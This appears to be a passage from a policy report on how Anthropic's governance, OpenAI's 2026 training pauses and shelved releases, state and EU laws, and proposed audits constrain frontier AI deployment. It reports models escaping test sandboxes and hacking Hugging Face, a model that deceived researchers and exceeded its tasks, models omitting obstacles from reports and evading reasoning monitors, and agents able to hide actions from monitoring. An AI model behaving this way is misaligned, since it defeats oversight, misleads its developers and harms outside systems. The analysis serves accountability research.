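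| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

The trust is meant to have five trustees, chosen for expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic points out that they hold no shares in the company and receive none of its profits. A delayed product therefore costs them no money. They elect four of the seven directors.

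The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each remaining founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the public shareholders on ordinary matters and choose the other three directors.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance shareholders' interests with that purpose, and in a company of this size they need to own about $2 million of shares. People harmed by a model could sue on other grounds, but not to enforce the company's purpose.

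### Who could stop a release

The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the safety policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any release that depends on it. They tell the board and the trust afterwards. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them. The officer's approval is supposed to be necessary, but the officer has no fixed term under the policy and no protection from dismissal beyond the usual ban on retaliating against staff who report violations.

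The board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive with four votes, and the trust elects four directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, which Boeing's board lacked before the 737 MAX crashes. The committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard.

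NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss Amodei. If the directors it elected refused to stop a dangerous release, the trust would have to remove them, find replacements and wait for the new board to vote. By then the model might have been on sale for weeks. The trust is better able to replace reckless managers over several months than to stop a single launch.

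Recent amendments have given the trustees more chance to act early. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief them regularly, arrange an outside review of a Risk Report if they ask for one, and get their approval for the reviewers. In July, however, it reduced the number of employees entitled to see the full reports. All staff with ordinary clearance used to receive them, but now Anthropic must give them to at least 200 of its roughly 5,300 employees, and the others get a lightly edited version. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of some information and its own growth, but the change leaves fewer people able to notice if something is missing from a report.

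The founders can also overrule the trust if enough employees side with them, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on a close reading of the filing. Employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged more have more influence. He also warns that one of the trust's four board seats is "trickier" than the rest, and losing one seat would cost the trust its majority.

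The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic from outside shareholders better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. If Amodei wanted to postpone a model, investors could complain or sell their shares but could not vote him out. If he and the other founders wanted to release one against the trust's wishes, they would need the support of employees, most of whom would probably have worked on the model and own shares in the company.

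The founders also have a lot of their own money at stake. Each holds between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A pause that lowered the price by a tenth would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. People that rich might not care much about losing $2 billion, but the trustees don't have to choose between a pause and their own money.

Once most of the founders have left, the Class F and Class E shares will expire, and the trust will be much harder to overrule. Mowshowitz doubts that it will put safety first even then, because he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

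### Whether it could afford to wait

In 2023 Anthropic promised to keep its finances ready for a pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and the offering brought in about $79 billion more. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion of the total due within a year. The company could pay that first year's bills about three times over without counting its revenue, and it could keep selling its existing models during a pause in training.

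A pause of several months therefore looks affordable. Anthropic might not be able to afford one that lasted years, because more than $800 billion of commitments would still come due and it might have only ageing models to pay for them with. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to speed up its own research. If management believes this, it will find even an affordable pause hard to accept.

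### What investors were told about safety

Anthropic warned investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurt shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit. The Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported other risk factors, concerning how the company would prevent its models from causing harm and protect itself from the resulting liability. Anthropic also mentioned possible blackmail by uncontrolled models.

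The warning about delay helps safety and also protects the company legally. An investor who bought shares after reading it would struggle to claim that Anthropic had deceived them if it later postponed a product.

Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He says the filing mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, and that Anthropic made clear it would not slow down alone. The company will accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and have continuing access, but it wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Amodei had called for such a slowdown in a September essay, arguing that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

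Securities law gives a company good reason to be accurate about facts. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out something it had to include. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Damages are calculated from the offering price, which was $83 for Anthropic, so its shares would have to fall more than a quarter below their opening price before buyers could recover anything. If the shares fell to $73 because of a false statement about safety, the buyers' losses could reach $9.8 billion.

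Companies can also be sued for describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company after Google found a flaw that had exposed users' private data. An internal memo had warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators, and the company then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. It later settled for $350 million. An AI company would run a similar risk if it warned only that its models might break into other people's systems when they had already done so.

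The law does much less to make promises reliable. On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" before training and releasing its systems, and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise is broader than the current policy, in which Anthropic commits to delays in only two situations. He set no test for meeting it, and courts often dismiss such statements as too vague for investors to rely on. Even a specific promise is generally fraudulent only if the speaker did not mean it when making it. Anthropic may well have meant its 2023 pledge at the time, so its removal would be hard to challenge as fraud.

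A frank description of danger helps a company defend itself against shareholders, who can't complain about a risk they knew of. But someone injured by a model could use the same description as proof that the company knew, and the nonprofits that sued Anthropic a week before the listing were already quoting AI executives' public statements. For a lawyer worried about both kinds of plaintiff, the safest course is to mention every danger in general terms and say little about how likely it is or what the tests found. If Mowshowitz's description of the filing is right, Anthropic did something close to that.

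## OpenAI's halted training and shelved release in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice halted much of the training of its most capable models. It also released one flagship model with restrictions and dropped the next one. Its customers kept using its existing models, as Anthropic's did when Anthropic paused some of its work that summer, but OpenAI also gave up a product it had planned to sell. These decisions are probably the best evidence so far that tests can stop an AI company from doing something profitable, although most came after an embarrassing public failure.

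### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got onto the internet, compromised parts of the company's research systems and broke into Hugging Face. The main cause was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

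The behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI concluded in its incident report that the safeguards on its products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, but at the time it monitored only the research it considered riskiest. It later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is a wide margin, even though a replay is an easier test than a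 new attack because OpenAI already knew what the system had to catch.

METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their assignment therefore left out most of the period in which OpenAI had missed the warnings.

### What the Preparedness Framework required

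Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed this work in stages. Its safety framework had little to do with that first halt, but it mattered a good deal for Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing to release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High for models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and Critical for models that create a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

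A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI's instruction is to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

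The instruction is strict, but OpenAI had not written the standard when it published the framework in April 2025. The company risked having to write one while a valuable model was on hold, and the halt would last only until it had specified a standard it considered good enough. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees both.

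OpenAI also reserved the right to change its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI said it would make such a change only if it confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly admitted the change, judged that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards at a more protective level. Anthropic's exception for competitors also required a public admission, but it was broader than OpenAI's because it let Anthropic go ahead when the total risk was already high. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause in 2026.

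### Astra's delay and release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took these steps after an inconclusive result, whereas two years earlier the testers of GPT-4o would have needed a clearly alarming one to change the launch.

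OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a wider pause, in which the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued.

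Some training of Astra also continued where it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could argue that this was consistent with "halt further development" because those requirements amounted to the missing Critical standard. It could also argue that the rule did not yet apply, because it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. Both arguments are reasonable, which leaves the company much to decide for itself even under a rule that sounds absolute.

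Further tests settled the question of Astra's abilities. It scored 100% on a public test of developing attacks from known flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found two previously unknown flaws while taking it. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model.

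The company also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 1 − 0.915⁸, or about 51%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also monitors for attackers across conversations, but the calculation shows why it could not rely on refusals alone.

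OpenAI also ran a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could try to compromise the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though part of it could come from Astra recognising that it was being tested.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

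### Eleven days without training

On 20 September a configuration error let a research model reach the internet during training. Business Today reports that the new monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a staff member started reviewing the alert three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's "kill switch failed".

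OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and their internal use with tools. It had teams of AI agents attack its research environment, and they found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. The company fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The agents also found a serious flaw in a data-compression tool that many other companies use. The tool's maintainers released a corrected version, so most of the benefit of that discovery went to people outside OpenAI, who had paid nothing for the pause.

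OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI seems to have based its decision to restart mainly on its own tests.

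### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the release. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing the New York Times, attributes the cancellation to a failure to meet safety standards.

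OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It does not appear to have published the test scores, so outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short or whether another company would have released it.

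The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for a model's capabilities, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave. That decision fits better with a rule OpenAI announced after it had to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, which said that deception or unreliability could block a launch even when other results were good. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be the first major model that OpenAI has publicly admitted holding back for such reasons.

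On 28 September OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, about whether a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These would make a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra easier to check. They would also give plaintiffs a summary of every danger the company knew about, so OpenAI's willingness to write them suggests that fear of legal discovery does not always stop companies from documenting risks.

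### What restraint cost

OpenAI said that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no dollar figure. It estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so ten weeks of monitored work would need as much computing power as twelve weeks without monitoring. If all the company's research were monitored this way, the monitoring would take as much computing power away from research every ten weeks as a two-week pause. The real share is smaller, but the monitoring continues after training resumes, so it could easily end up taking more computing power than the pause.

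| Decision | What prompted it | How long it held | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause research runs with code or internet tools, July | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI restored runs one by one, with many still paused on 18 August | Products for customers |
| Pause reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The attack and Astra's early results | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller runs and product work |
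| Slow Astra's development, 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | Release on 3 September, with restrictions | Astra work that met the new security rules |
| Pause frontier training and tool use, 20 September | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | New product releases |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | No release, with a successor on 17 November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models |

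Shelving the model probably hurt OpenAI less than one might expect from the loss of a flagship. OpenAI had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the news. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* reports that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay, its developer event, just after the news. The new Sol reportedly came close to Astra in ability.

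GPT-6.1 Sol was also much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI charged developers $10 per million tokens (pieces of text) of output for Sol and about $50 for Astra. If a developer would otherwise have gone to a competitor, Sol earned OpenAI $10 per million tokens that it would have lost. But if the developer would have stayed with Astra, OpenAI lost about $40 in revenue per million tokens, though the smaller model also cost less to run. Offering Sol as a substitute therefore reduced the money OpenAI lost by holding back, but did not eliminate the loss.

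The wait was also fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between 17 and 47 days after a launch planned for October. A company with one model and no successor nearly ready would have had much more to lose. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that it will hold back a flagship when it has something else to sell, but weaker evidence that it would do so without a substitute.

A substitute may also preserve some of the risk. In the later GPT-6.2 versions, both Sol and Astra reached the Critical cyber threshold. On an internal test of attacking recently disclosed flaws, Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts and Astra in 53.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If the GPT-6.1 versions were similarly close, keeping Astra off the market would have done little to stop criminals who could use Sol instead. It would still have protected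 users from Astra's tendency to deceive them and exceed its instructions, which was OpenAI's reason for holding it back.

### The model that replaced it

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released to the public at the High threshold for self-improvement, meaning it could help substantially with AI research. Before using it more widely inside the company, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and built a central system that can watch and stop the model's tasks. OpenAI also made a commercial sacrifice by tightening the default limits on cyber help. The limits made GPT-6.2 Astra less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work, which customers pay for.

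OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI said it was investigating the cause. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor communication about its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been better than the shelved model, but nobody outside the company can tell without GPT-6.1's scores.

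GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz accepts that the monitors can still catch some sabotage, but expects they will soon have little value where they matter most. If he is right, OpenAI's next decision to release or shelve a model will be based on weaker evidence, even if the company follows its procedures exactly.

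The launch came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI therefore had strong commercial reasons to end the delay when it did, though the timing may be a coincidence.

### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's leadership makes release decisions, but the board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule it. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. That September, Altman left the committee, and OpenAI gave it the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

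The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its main business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, could have challenged the change because they supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based. They agreed not to oppose it if OpenAI met several conditions.

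The committee had to remain part of the nonprofit. It can demand safeguards and stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but can only observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

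On paper this is stronger than Anthropic's arrangement, in which the trust can replace directors but cannot stop a particular launch. It would also be harder for OpenAI to abandon conditions it agreed with two attorneys general than it was for Anthropic to amend its own policy. But at the time of the restructuring, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were overseeing.

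It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its power to halt a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had, saying its proceedings were confidential. OpenAI's two long posts about the August pauses mention neither the committee nor the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the advisory group "may" review the company's safety decisions and that the committee may oversee them. Managers might have made every decision themselves, or they might have acted because they expected the committee to use its veto, and outsiders have no way to confirm which.

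### An earlier board that OpenAI and Microsoft bypassed

OpenAI also once shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to review and approve major new models before either company deployed them.

In 2022 Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early form of GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the safety board had not approved the test. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed using it without the board's prior review.

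In *The Optimist* (2025), the journalist Keach Hagey describes two further episodes. By her account, Altman told OpenAI's directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but when the director Helen Toner asked for proof, she found it had approved only one. Altman later told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. The company's top lawyer told Murati he had not said this.

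Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, included the second episode in material he gave the directors before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and that Murati had supplied most of its screenshots. His testimony confirms that he made the accusation, but not that every example was accurate. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days. A law firm it hired later concluded that the directors had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

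If these accounts are right, people could bypass the Deployment Safety Board without overruling it. Microsoft could start a test without asking the board, and an executive could tell a colleague that its approval was unnecessary. The Safety and Security Committee has more formal power, but it also depends on managers to tell it about a model and describe the test results honestly. A system that automatically blocked any release without a recorded approval would be harder to get around than a rule that relies on staff to ask for approval.

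### Procedures or pressure

OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The case of Astra supports this, because Astra had no part in the attack and OpenAI slowed its development within a day of deciding that it might be Critical, as its 2025 framework required. GPT-6.1 Astra is even better evidence, because internal tests exposed its faults before any customer had used it. No earlier model had reached the Critical threshold, so the lack of similar pauses before 2026 does not prove that the procedures were inactive.

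The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against the procedures. Models had been misbehaving since May, but OpenAI halted the research only after the models had broken into another company. The isolation rules and wider monitoring that caught September's escape came afterwards. The attack also drew attention from officials with power over OpenAI, and in August, 15 state attorneys general asked the company to stop the kind of test that had led to it.

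OpenAI halted the affected research before the attorneys general wrote, so their letter cannot explain the first pause. Eight states sued over ChatGPT on 14 October, after OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and resumed training, so those suits cannot explain either decision. But Florida and many families had already sued, and those cases would have given OpenAI an obvious reason not to release a model that deceived its testers.

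The July attack most likely led OpenAI to impose stricter standards, and the company then did not go ahead with GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed tests against them. Testing alone had not been enough in May and June, when staff did not act on warning signs. Public pressure could not have revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, because the public had never used the model, so OpenAI needed tests to find them. Without the July attack, though, it probably would not have taken the results seriously.

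## Laws and outside auditors that require, check or shelter safety tests

OpenAI wrote the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests itself and kept the scores private. Another company could have set a lower standard or skipped the tests. Lawmakers can influence those choices by requiring tests, having outsiders check them, or protecting companies from some of the legal consequences of finding a danger. American states have so far mostly required companies to publish what they do, which has limited effect on a company that prefers not to test.

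### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

These large developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators and decides on releases. By the day it releases a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outsiders were involved. Every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models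 it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's SB 53 addresses two of the excuses companies gave in 2025. Google delayed its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model was generally available, but the law's deadline depends on when outsiders can first use a model, whatever the company calls the release. The law makes an exception for models shared mainly for development or evaluation, which a company might try to stretch. It also defines "frontier" by a fixed amount of computing power, so OpenAI could not exclude a model like GPT-4.1 just because a stronger one was coming out two days later.

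SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control. The law therefore does not cover the way ChatGPT talked to Adam Raine. It may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face either, because a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone is physically hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can count without any injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

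A company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework or falsely claims to have run it. But the company writes the framework, so it can probably comply by describing a few easy tests and running them. It can also loosen the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Those reasons should at least help researchers learn whether companies revise their rules because of new evidence or because of competition.

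### Who can report a skipped test

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. If they reasonably believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or breaking the law, they can tell the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act, and the company may not punish them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

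Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send them monthly updates, and show the reports to directors and officers every quarter. At GM and Boeing, warnings stopped below the board. Directors who receive such a report and ignore it would find it harder to defend themselves in an oversight suit.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover conversations with reporters, so they would not have protected the people who told the Washington Post about OpenAI's week of tests on GPT-4o, even if their jobs had qualified them. Legislators may have wanted to keep dangerous technical details out of the press, but the law gives employees no other protected way to report a concern if the authorities do not respond.

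### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York's law is stricter than California's about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act lacks California's special protections for whistleblowers, so employees must rely on New York's general employment law.

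Illinois's SB 315 also largely copies California's law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis written for California legislators. SB 315's main addition is an annual outside audit, starting in 2028.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and directly requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to document that testing. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

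In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the day of release, or an interim report by that day and the full one within 15 business days. They publish a summary of the report only where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks. They must also use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused, but the AI Act binds all five companies.

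| Law | When it applies | Does a company that never runs a test break it? | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Only if its own framework promised the test | Company must say how far it used them |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Much as in California, but an auditor should notice | Annual audit of compliance |
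| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Yes | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |

European whistleblower rules are broader too. Since August 2026 they have covered breaches of the AI Act, and they protect contractors as well as employees. They also protect people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

### The size of the fines

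California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about their models and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the fines do not apply to them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

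For a company that takes in $70 billion a year, the largest California fine, $1 million, equals about seven and a half minutes of revenue, and the largest European fine, $2.1 billion, equals about 11 days. In the first section's example, records made testing $5 million more expensive than not testing. The California fine would not change that decision even if the company were sure to pay it. The European fine would change it even if the chance of having to pay were only one in 400.

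The comparison is a little unfair to California, because one skipped test could lead to several violations, such as ignoring the framework and then making a false statement about it. Being caught would also embarrass the company and help anyone suing it, since SB 53 leaves all other legal duties in place. But the attorney general still has to find out that the test was skipped, and may only be able to learn that from a whistleblower or an auditor.

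No company appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws, despite the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. The Commission has been able to fine AI developers over these duties only since August 2026. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will show how many incidents companies reported but won't identify the companies.

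### Four levels of audit

An auditor with enough access could find a skipped test without waiting for an employee to report it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that published reports aren't enough, because many important details are properly confidential and take an expert to interpret. Under their proposal, auditors would see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do when they audit a company's finances.

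The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lower levels auditors mostly believe what the company tells them, while at the highest they assume it might be lying.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly querying versions of one system | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in policies | Undisclosed systems, and differences between policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
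| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | Sloppy testing and selective use of good results | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
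| 4, very high | Continuous, with unannounced inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think level 2 would be possible by mid-2026 if companies agreed on methods and ways to protect their secrets. Levels 3 and 4 need technology that does not yet exist, such as reliable records of what every chip was used for.

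A level 1 audit of GPT-4o might have repeated some of OpenAI's tests and found nothing wrong. Level 2 auditors would also have read the release records and interviewed the testers, so they would probably have heard that the preparedness team was short of time. At Instagram, level 2 auditors might have asked researchers about the figures that lawyers removed from their slides. A company determined to hide something could still mislead auditors at this level.

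Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the company. Auditors might approve the main product and never see a riskier model that only staff use, like the research model behind the attack on Hugging Face. A company might switch on a new tool after the audit, or connect a model that is safe in conversation to software that lets it do harm. It might also protect its product well but leave the model's weights easy to steal. They want auditors to examine the whole company and to withdraw their approval automatically when something important changes.

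At these prices, the fee would be trivial for a large developer, which would care more about the time, the access auditors need and the chance of a bad result. A level 2 audit takes months, while a new model typically leads the field for about seven weeks, so few companies would agree to delay every release for a full audit. Auditors would have to start before a model was ready or work inside the company all year.

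### Who pays the auditor

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could earn money from audits, including METR and Apollo Research. They acknowledge that an auditor might go easy on a company in the hope of more work, which is the more serious conflict of interest. They say that payment should never depend on the result, but that this rule is not enough. At level 3, they want someone other than the company to pay.

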